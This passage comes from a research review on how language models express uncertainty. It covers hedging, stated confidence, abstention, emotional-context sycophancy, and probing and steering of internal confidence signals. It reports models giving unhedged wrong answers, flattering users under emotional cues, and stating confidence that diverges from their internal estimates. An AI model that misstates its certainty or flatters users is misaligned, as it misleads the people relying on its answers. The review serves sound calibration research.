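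The abstentions protected users more than the hedges did. Unhedged wrong answers made up about 30% of replies to the full questions and 25% of replies to the reduced ones. The share was lower for the reduced questions because the models often asked for the missing information instead of guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers they gave to reduced questions named the assumption behind them or noted that something was missing.

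### How the labels affected the result

The two raters made a serious error when they first labelled these replies. Both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the study's rules counted them as abstentions. They had still agreed closely on which answers were right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before the analysis, the team used an AI system to help review 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language, and relabelled 247 of them, all but nine of which were replies to reduced questions.

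Counting all 238 of those replies as wrong would have raised the error rate on reduced questions from 52% to about 68%. The raters had made the same mistake, so their close agreement hid the problem. An earlier release of the study used the uncorrected labels, so its figures aren't comparable.

The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the hedging labels, with a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring the labels again, they agreed on all 359 replies that both had rated. This shows that they applied the same rule the second time, but other readers might apply a different one. The middle category includes replies with words such as "likely" and "generally" as well as plain statements, so some of the 75.3% of wrong answers "without a hedge" did contain a mild warning.

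The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging, since "I think" adds words without adding facts. Hedging may also have been affected by 14 questions that referred to answer options the models never saw. Excluding these questions lowers the error rates to 34.1% for full questions and 48.8% for reduced ones, so they don't explain the effect of the missing referent.

### Prompts that sound less competent

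Models' hedging seems to vary with the style of the user's message. Deas and McKeown (2025) studied this in three small models in *Artificial Impressions*. They had each model write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained a probe to recover those traits from the model's internal activity as it processed the messages. The probe scores how warm and how competent the writer of a message seems.

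Next, they applied the probe to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and used a word list to count hedges in the models' replies. The list also included vague attributions and empty praise. Their regression, with the lengths of the message and reply held constant, has roughly this form:

expected number of hedges = exp(b₀ + b₁ × competence + b₂ × warmth + length terms)

A coefficient b₁ of −1.18 means that a message with a competence score of 1 should get exp(−1.18) = 0.31 times as many hedges as one with a score of 0. The table compares the regression with the plain averages.

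| Model | Competence coefficient | Predicted ratio, score of 1 to 0 | Average hedges, low competence | Average hedges, high competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.06 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.18 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The coefficient is significant for all three models, but the differences between the plain averages are not. The strong effect therefore depends on the statistical adjustments and on using the probe's full range of scores. The paper's text reports fewer hedges in response to low-competence messages, but its table shows slightly more. Warmth had no consistent relation to hedging.

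Even if the association is real, the impression of low competence may not cause the hedging. People who write casually may also ask vaguer questions or ask about topics that need more qualified answers. A controlled test would ask the same question in two styles and compare the replies.

Such a test would matter for fairness. When Deas and McKeown ran the probe on pairs of equivalent texts, it gave lower competence scores to those in African American Language than to those in mainstream American English. If low scores cause hedging, speakers of African American Language could get more hedged answers to the same questions, but the study didn't measure hedging on those texts.

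Telling a model who is asking doesn't always change its caution as expected. Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia, and found that claimed expertise didn't clearly reduce safety caveats. Caveats appeared in 90.8% of replies when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Unrequested hedging could change differently, because a hedge expresses doubt about whether an answer is true, while these caveats warn about danger.

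### Emotional context

Telling a model about a user's emotional state can increase its use of both hedges and boosters. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. In some conditions, the system prompt also described the user as recently sad, lonely, distressed, angry, joyful, content or optimistic. Comparing each emotion with the version that left it out, for each model, gives 49 comparisons.

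Models used significantly more boosters per sentence in 42 of these comparisons and significantly more hedges in 35. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the change in boosters as modest. Emotional context would appear to make models sound more certain if a study counted only boosters, and less certain if it counted only hedges.

Some of the boosters may not express certainty about facts. The researchers took their list partly from a tool for measuring sentiment, and a word such as "absolutely" also appears in reassurances like "your feelings are absolutely valid". Consistent with this, boosters were most common in replies that agreed with the user or took no position, while replies that disagreed had more hedges.

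The mix of replies also changed. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's share of replies that took no position rose by 63 points on opinions it had rejected when judging them as a stranger's. Since replies without a position contain more boosters, the average number of boosters could rise even if the wording of each type of reply stayed the same. Comparing only replies with the same position would separate the two effects. The posts were opinions, so the study can't show whether the extra boosters made the models overconfident.

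### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them consistently, even if people use them differently. If its "fairly certain" answers were right 70% of the time on every task, a developer could treat the phrase as 70%. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for this consistency with seven models and seven sets of questions. Their prompt asked for the hedges by requiring one expression of certainty per answer.

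For each phrase, they measured the accuracy of answers containing it on one part of a dataset. They then used that accuracy as the model's confidence whenever the phrase appeared in new answers, from the same dataset or another. The table shows ECE in percentage points for five of the models and the average of all seven.

| Model | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, other datasets | Stated number |
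|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

On the same dataset, the phrases were on average twice as well calibrated as the numbers the models stated, but on other datasets they were slightly worse. The order of the phrases when ranked by accuracy also often changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

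Much of this instability comes from differences in how hard the datasets are. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase correlated with the model's overall accuracy, at 0.76 on average. Suppose that "fairly certain" always doubles the odds that an answer is right. On an easy dataset with 90% accuracy, the odds rise from 9 to 18, so answers with the phrase are right 95% of the time. On a hard dataset with 50% accuracy, the odds rise from 1 to 2, so answers with the phrase are right 67% of the time. A developer who applied the 95% figure to the hard dataset would be 28 points too confident.

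Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedges with the model's internal confidence rather than with its accuracy. They estimated internal confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original sentence. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, with a prompt that invited at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain.

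The internal confidence associated with a given phrase also changed between tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicting internal confidence from the phrase gave an average error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.22 on others. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases were all associated with nearly the same internal confidence. This makes the confidence easy to predict but the choice of phrase almost uninformative. Similarly, a model can have a low ECE by always stating its average accuracy.

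For most of the models Liu and Cohan tested, whether a model hedges at all is a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, most models' rankings of their phrases had correlations of 0.68 or more across datasets. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it held steady for one small model.

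Some models have trouble putting probabilities into words even when they are given the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for an event and had them pick a description from a fixed list, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". For most models, the match between words and probabilities changed with the subject, such as floods, cancer or restaurant bookings. The subject had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, which always chose the same phrase for the same input and stayed close to experts' definitions of the phrases. If strong models hedge inconsistently in their own answers, the main reason is probably not an inability to match phrases to probabilities.

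### Telling a model that it knows its own uncertainty

A developer might try to improve a model's hedges with a metacognitive prompt, which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and has special access to internal signals of it. Earlier work found that this prompt makes hedges, as people would read them, match the model's internal confidence more closely. Liu and Cohan tested whether it also makes the hedges more distinct from one another.

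The measure of distinctness was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the phrases' internal confidence values divided by their mean. If three phrases correspond to internal confidence of 60%, 75% and 90%, the coefficient is 0.16. If they correspond to 70%, 75% and 80%, it is 0.05, and a reader learns much less from the choice of phrase.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Metacognitive prompt |
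|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The phrases became less distinct in all four models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a model could improve the average fit by replacing blunt statements with mild hedges, even if it uses different hedges almost interchangeably. A developer who tests such a prompt should therefore check both how strong the hedges sound and whether answers with different hedges differ in accuracy.

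### Readers in seven languages

The same level of confidence can also come across differently in different languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Seven to ten speakers of each language then gave lower and upper limits for how confident the AI seemed.

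Averaged over the four levels, the range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the phrases meant to express the least confidence, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to those meant to express the most. Terranova and colleagues attribute this to differences between languages and cultures. But the raters in each language judged different phrases, and GPT-5 mini may have written stronger hedges in Japanese than in Italian. Native speakers would have to confirm that the phrases are equivalent before the gap could be attributed to the readers.

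The team then tested 23 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, this time asking for hedges. Answer probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges as people would read them, and finally stated percentages. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, and calibration still differed by language after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

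The answer probabilities were also less well calibrated when the models were asked to hedge. Their average ECE was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included five examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge. The design doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the request. When the models had to write an answer without seeing options, the hedges were slightly better calibrated than the average token probability (ECE of 0.49 compared with 0.54), but both were very poorly calibrated.

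Instruction tuning made the models' answer probabilities worse calibrated but improved their hedges and stated percentages. In the experiments that put a proposed answer in the model's or the user's turn, tuning had also worsened the confidence that models gave when asked. Models there rated answers that researchers supplied, while models here had to produce an answer and a confidence expression in the right format. Base models often fail to do this, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions better.

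### Why models leave out hedges

Sadi and colleagues' paired questions differed only in whether the referent was present, so removing it caused the additional errors. The pairs don't explain why most of the wrong answers sounded sure. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, so a model may have been internally confident in its guess, or it may have been unsure and not expressed it. Sadi and colleagues therefore limit their claims to behaviour.

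Training is a plausible cause of the second kind of failure. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained further on human preferences used more boosters. The team also examined an open-source reward model, which scores replies during this kind of training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

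People's preference against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's penalty for it. In the datasets used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may also have rejected some hedged replies because the content was worse. The reward model scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so its penalty may not carry over to complete replies. Successive versions of GPT-3 differ in more than their preference training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training.

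Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the reduced questions again, with and without the request for concise answers, and sampling several replies to each. If a model keeps naming the same chief, it is confident in its guess, and better wording alone won't help. If it names a different chief each time but never hedges, the variation is a usable sign of uncertainty that its replies don't express.

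## Interventions inside the network

If a prompt raises a model's stated confidence from 70% to 90%, the model's internal estimate of being right may have risen, or only its report may have changed. Outputs alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have measured and altered the activity inside models. They have found activity that predicts accuracy and separate activity that controls stated confidence. Altering the activity that controls stated confidence changes the number a model reports and, in some tests, whether it answers. Most of these experiments didn't vary demonstrations or conversation history, so they show only that context could change the report without changing the estimate.

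### What outputs can't show

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 open-weight models. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened this correlation. Very high confidence scores in the demonstrations also raised the models' own scores, so models seem to copy the numbers they are shown.

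These results suggest but don't establish that only the reported confidence changed. If a cue pushes most scores to 9 or 10 out of 10, little variation remains, so the correlation can fall regardless of what happened inside the model. Answer probability is also an output, and it may differ from any internal estimate of whether the answer is correct.

### Probes, steering and circuit tracing

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from them. For example, researchers can record a model's activations on 1,000 questions, note which questions it answers correctly, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts correctness. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations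 contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation steering tests whether activity along a direction has an effect. Researchers average the activations in high-confidence cases, subtract the average in low-confidence cases, and add the difference v to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + sv

Here s is the steering strength, and a negative s steers towards low confidence. If stated confidence rises when s is positive and falls when s is negative, the direction affects the confidence the model reports.

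Researchers use circuit tracing to find the parts of the network that contribute to an effect. These are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers might run a model on two prompts that differ only in whether the proposed answer is "Lima" or "Quito", then copy one part's activity from the first run into the second. If stated confidence moves towards its level in the first run, that part accounts for some of the difference in confidence.

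### Accuracy and stated confidence lie in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked only how likely the model was to answer correctly. They measured accuracy on each question over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with accuracy, although the prompt asked only for an answer.

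The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe's direction and that of a second probe, fitted to stated confidence, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A context could therefore push activity along the confidence direction and leave the accuracy probe's reading almost unchanged.

Two signals can be correlated on real questions even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, x and y, that nearly always rose and fell together. A probe that read only x and one that read only y would have a cosine of 0, but their readings would be strongly correlated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also almost always have a cosine near zero. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average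 angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 for random sets. This is better evidence that the signals are separate, but it still compares directions rather than readings.

The accuracy probe may also have learned which questions look hard. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set passed their checks, which included the probe beating this classifier at some layer. But in nine of those 11, the probe did no better than the classifier at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

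If only the context changes, a probe that mostly detects question difficulty would give similar readings, even if irrelevant text had made the model less accurate. Similar readings would then be weak evidence that the model's own estimate had stayed the same.

One prompt change did alter the relation between the two signals. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy, calculated this time from differences in average activity, had a cosine of up to +0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at a different layer. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. However, their combined prompt asked for confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning couldn't have caused the reversal,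 though the request for a solution could have.

### Steering the report towards the estimate

Miao and Ungar built a steering vector by asking a model for its confidence with 11 prompts that called for different levels of certainty, then comparing its high-confidence and low-confidence replies to the same question. On mathematics problems, steering Mistral-7B lowered its average stated confidence from 64.7% to 23.1% or raised it to 99.0%, depending on the direction. A vector built from mathematics problems also worked on factual questions, and vectors built from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where the mathematics vector moved confidence on MMLU only between 58% and 69%.

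They then used the accuracy probe to set the strength for each question. If the probe estimated a 40% chance of success, they chose the strength that produced an average stated confidence of 40%. The table shows ECE in percentage points on the mathematics problems and includes *SteerConf*, which combines cautious and confident prompts, for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | *SteerConf* | Steered to match the probe |
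|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures imply anything from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

Steering lowered ECE by making the model's stated confidence repeat the probe's estimate, which was good. This supports a narrower claim than Miao and Ungar's conclusion that these models have the information they need but fail to use it when stating their confidence. A developer could get a similar benefit by showing users the probe's estimate directly, but the main comparison leaves out this option. The probe also had many measured accuracies to learn from, and there is no evidence that the model itself can turn the same activity into a probability.

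### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced which parts of two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2, raise stated confidence in wrong answers. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings. They then measured how much each connection contributed to this drop.

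Removing the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly MLP blocks in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across question sets.

The team also reworded the confidence question in three ways for the Qwen model, for example to "How certain are you that it is correct?" Of the ten most important components under the original wording, eight, seven and six stayed in the top ten under the three new wordings. Chance would give an overlap of well under one, since there are about 600 attention heads and MLP blocks. The same components therefore seem to be important under different wordings, although replacing the answer had only about half its original effect under two of them.

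Another control tested whether these components respond to the truth. The table shows the average effect of four ways of replacing wrong answers, such as the Qwen model's claim that Henry Feilden was an architect.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers | Top-ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
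| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated words | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by about as much when the replacement answer was wrong as when it was right. The components respond to which answer is in the context, but barely to whether it is correct. This is probably because the model had chosen the original answer itself, but not the replacements. If so, context could raise confidence by making an answer look more like one the model would give, without any new evidence that it is right.

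Weakening the ten components improved calibration. On the factual questions of PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But Llama's Brier score was best with milder steering, at 0.146 with an ECE of 0.063, compared with 0.161 at the strength that gave the lowest ECE. Stronger steering may have lowered ECE partly by pushing all of the model's confidence scores towards one low value. Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with Platt scaling, which fits a simple formula to the model's stated numbers and labelled answers. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE in all four cases they compared. Steering is therefore more useful here as evidence about the mechanism than as a practical correction.

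### Where the model computes its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer and then a request for confidence. The researchers focused on the line break immediately after the answer, where the model hasn't yet processed the request.

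Steering at this position changed stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also copied the line break's activity from one question to another. Activity from a low-confidence case lowered the model's confidence in an answer it had rated highly, and activity from a high-confidence case raised its confidence in an answer it had rated low, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between cases with similar confidence caused less disruption. This suggests that the line break position stores something about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

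A third test stopped the last token from drawing on particular earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could travel through the tokens in between.

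The model stores more than an answer probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. If a context makes stated confidence and answer probability diverge, this may be because they measure different things, not because the model misreports one of them.

The order of the prompt also limits what each kind of context can do, because the model's activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the request for confidence comes after the answer, rewording it can't change the information the model has already stored, but it can change how the model uses that information or lead it to compute something new. Demonstrations, system prompts and irrelevant text usually come before the answer, so they could change both the stored information and its later use.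 A user's objection to the first answer can affect what the model stores after its second answer, but not what it stored after the first.

A probe could also detect confidence one token after the line break, where steering had no effect. Information about confidence is therefore present at that token, but the model doesn't seem to use it there.

### Whether confidence decides if a model answers

If confidence affects whether a model answers or abstains, a context that raises it could change more than the wording of a reply. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each:

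1. The models answered, and the researchers measured answer probability and stated confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain below a given confidence threshold, which the researchers varied.

Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second in GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as question topic. Steering Gemma towards high confidence reduced abstention, and steering it towards low confidence increased it.

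The steering result follows partly from the method. The researchers derived the vector by comparing cases with a large and a small margin between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 in the large-margin cases and 0.27 in the small-margin cases, so the vector may partly represent the choice to abstain. In their statistical analysis, most of the effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, a large enough shift of this kind reduces abstention by definition.

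Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided some of this problem in Gemma 4 31B by building two vectors before the model had any option to abstain. One vector came from cases with high and low stated confidence, and the other came from cases with high and low answer probability. After he removed what the two had in common, steering towards low stated confidence still made the model abstain more. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part specific to answer probability also affected abstention.

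Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. A probe on activity just after the answer predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66, and the directions for abstention and correctness had a cosine of −0.01. However, the model's activity should predict abstention better than correctness even if stated confidence is a genuine but inaccurate estimate of whether the answer is correct, because the model itself decides whether to abstain, while correctness also depends on facts it may not have.

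He also removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain. In the four models tested without long reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence is therefore more than a noisy copy of the evidence in the answer probabilities. It could still contain a consistent error, such as treating a familiar name as a sign that an answer is right, which would also affect abstention without improving accuracy.

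### When context changes the internal signal

The experiment closest to the missing one varied the conversation history and measured whether a model's activity marked an answer as factual. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, each paired with both answers. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. A negative difference means the model's activity marks the false answer as more factual than the true one.

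In the first test, a user announced "opposite day", followed by two example questions with false answers. The difference then became negative for unrelated science questions too, and accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Because the probe might have been tracking only which answer the conversation called for, the researchers trained a new one that also had to identify true answers on opposite day.

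The new probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions about the topic of the conversation. After a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the probe rated the false answers as more factual. On general questions, accuracy was still 95.0% and the probe still rated the true answers as more factual. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with each speaker's side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

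Context can therefore change an internal signal along with the answer. The back-and-forth in the debate suggests that the signal follows the role the model is playing, as Lampinen and colleagues propose, rather than a lasting change in what it has learned. But their probe measured factuality, not confidence, and they did not directly test whether the signal caused the answers.

Their results also show that using a confidence probe from one context in another is risky. If the probe's reading changes after ten turns, the model's estimate may have changed, or the direction it reads may no longer represent the same thing. Steering along a direction sometimes had the opposite effect later in the conversation. The calibration probe for conversations with objecting users also worked much better when it had separate training targets for each turn.

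### An experiment that would close the gap

None of these studies varies demonstrations or earlier turns while also intervening on confidence inside the model. An experiment could combine the two by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing only the text before them. A suitable starting point is Rodionov and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-32B rated the same reasoning as more certain when irrelevant text came first. Other versions could use confident or hesitant demonstrations, or earlier turns in which a user agreed or objected.

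Suppose a model states 70% confidence without the added context and 90% with it. The researchers would take the activations just after the answer in the first run and copy them into the same place in the second, leaving the added context in the prompt.

| Stated confidence after copying | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Falls to about 70% | The context changed what the model stored after its answer |
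| Stays at about 90% | The context changed how the model later turned that information into a number |
| Falls part of the way | Both changed, or the model also stored the information elsewhere |

Copying activity between two runs with the same context would show how much the procedure itself disrupts the model. The researchers would also need questions where the model's confidence starts well below 100%.

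A change in what the model stored could reflect its readiness to commit to an answer rather than its estimate of being right. To tell which, researchers would have to measure accuracy over repeated attempts in each context, train the accuracy probe on several contexts, and test it on contexts it hadn't seen. If copying the activity changed stated confidence but not the reading from a probe that passed this test, the context would have changed the report without changing the accuracy signal.

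They could also vary the number of demonstrations and the steering strength together, as Bigelow and colleagues did when they used both to push Llama-3.1-8B into a persona. There, steering shifted the starting belief in their earlier formula:

log-odds = b + as + γN^(1−α)

Each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, on top of the effect of the demonstrations. The same steering can therefore change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the demonstrations that precede it. Adding 2 to log-odds of −4 raises a probability from 2% to 12%, while adding 2 to log-odds of −1 raises it from 27% to 73%. If stated confidence followed the same pattern, researchers could predict how much steering would cancel the effect of a given number of confident demonstrations. They could then check whether that amount of steering also restored the model's original rate of abstention.
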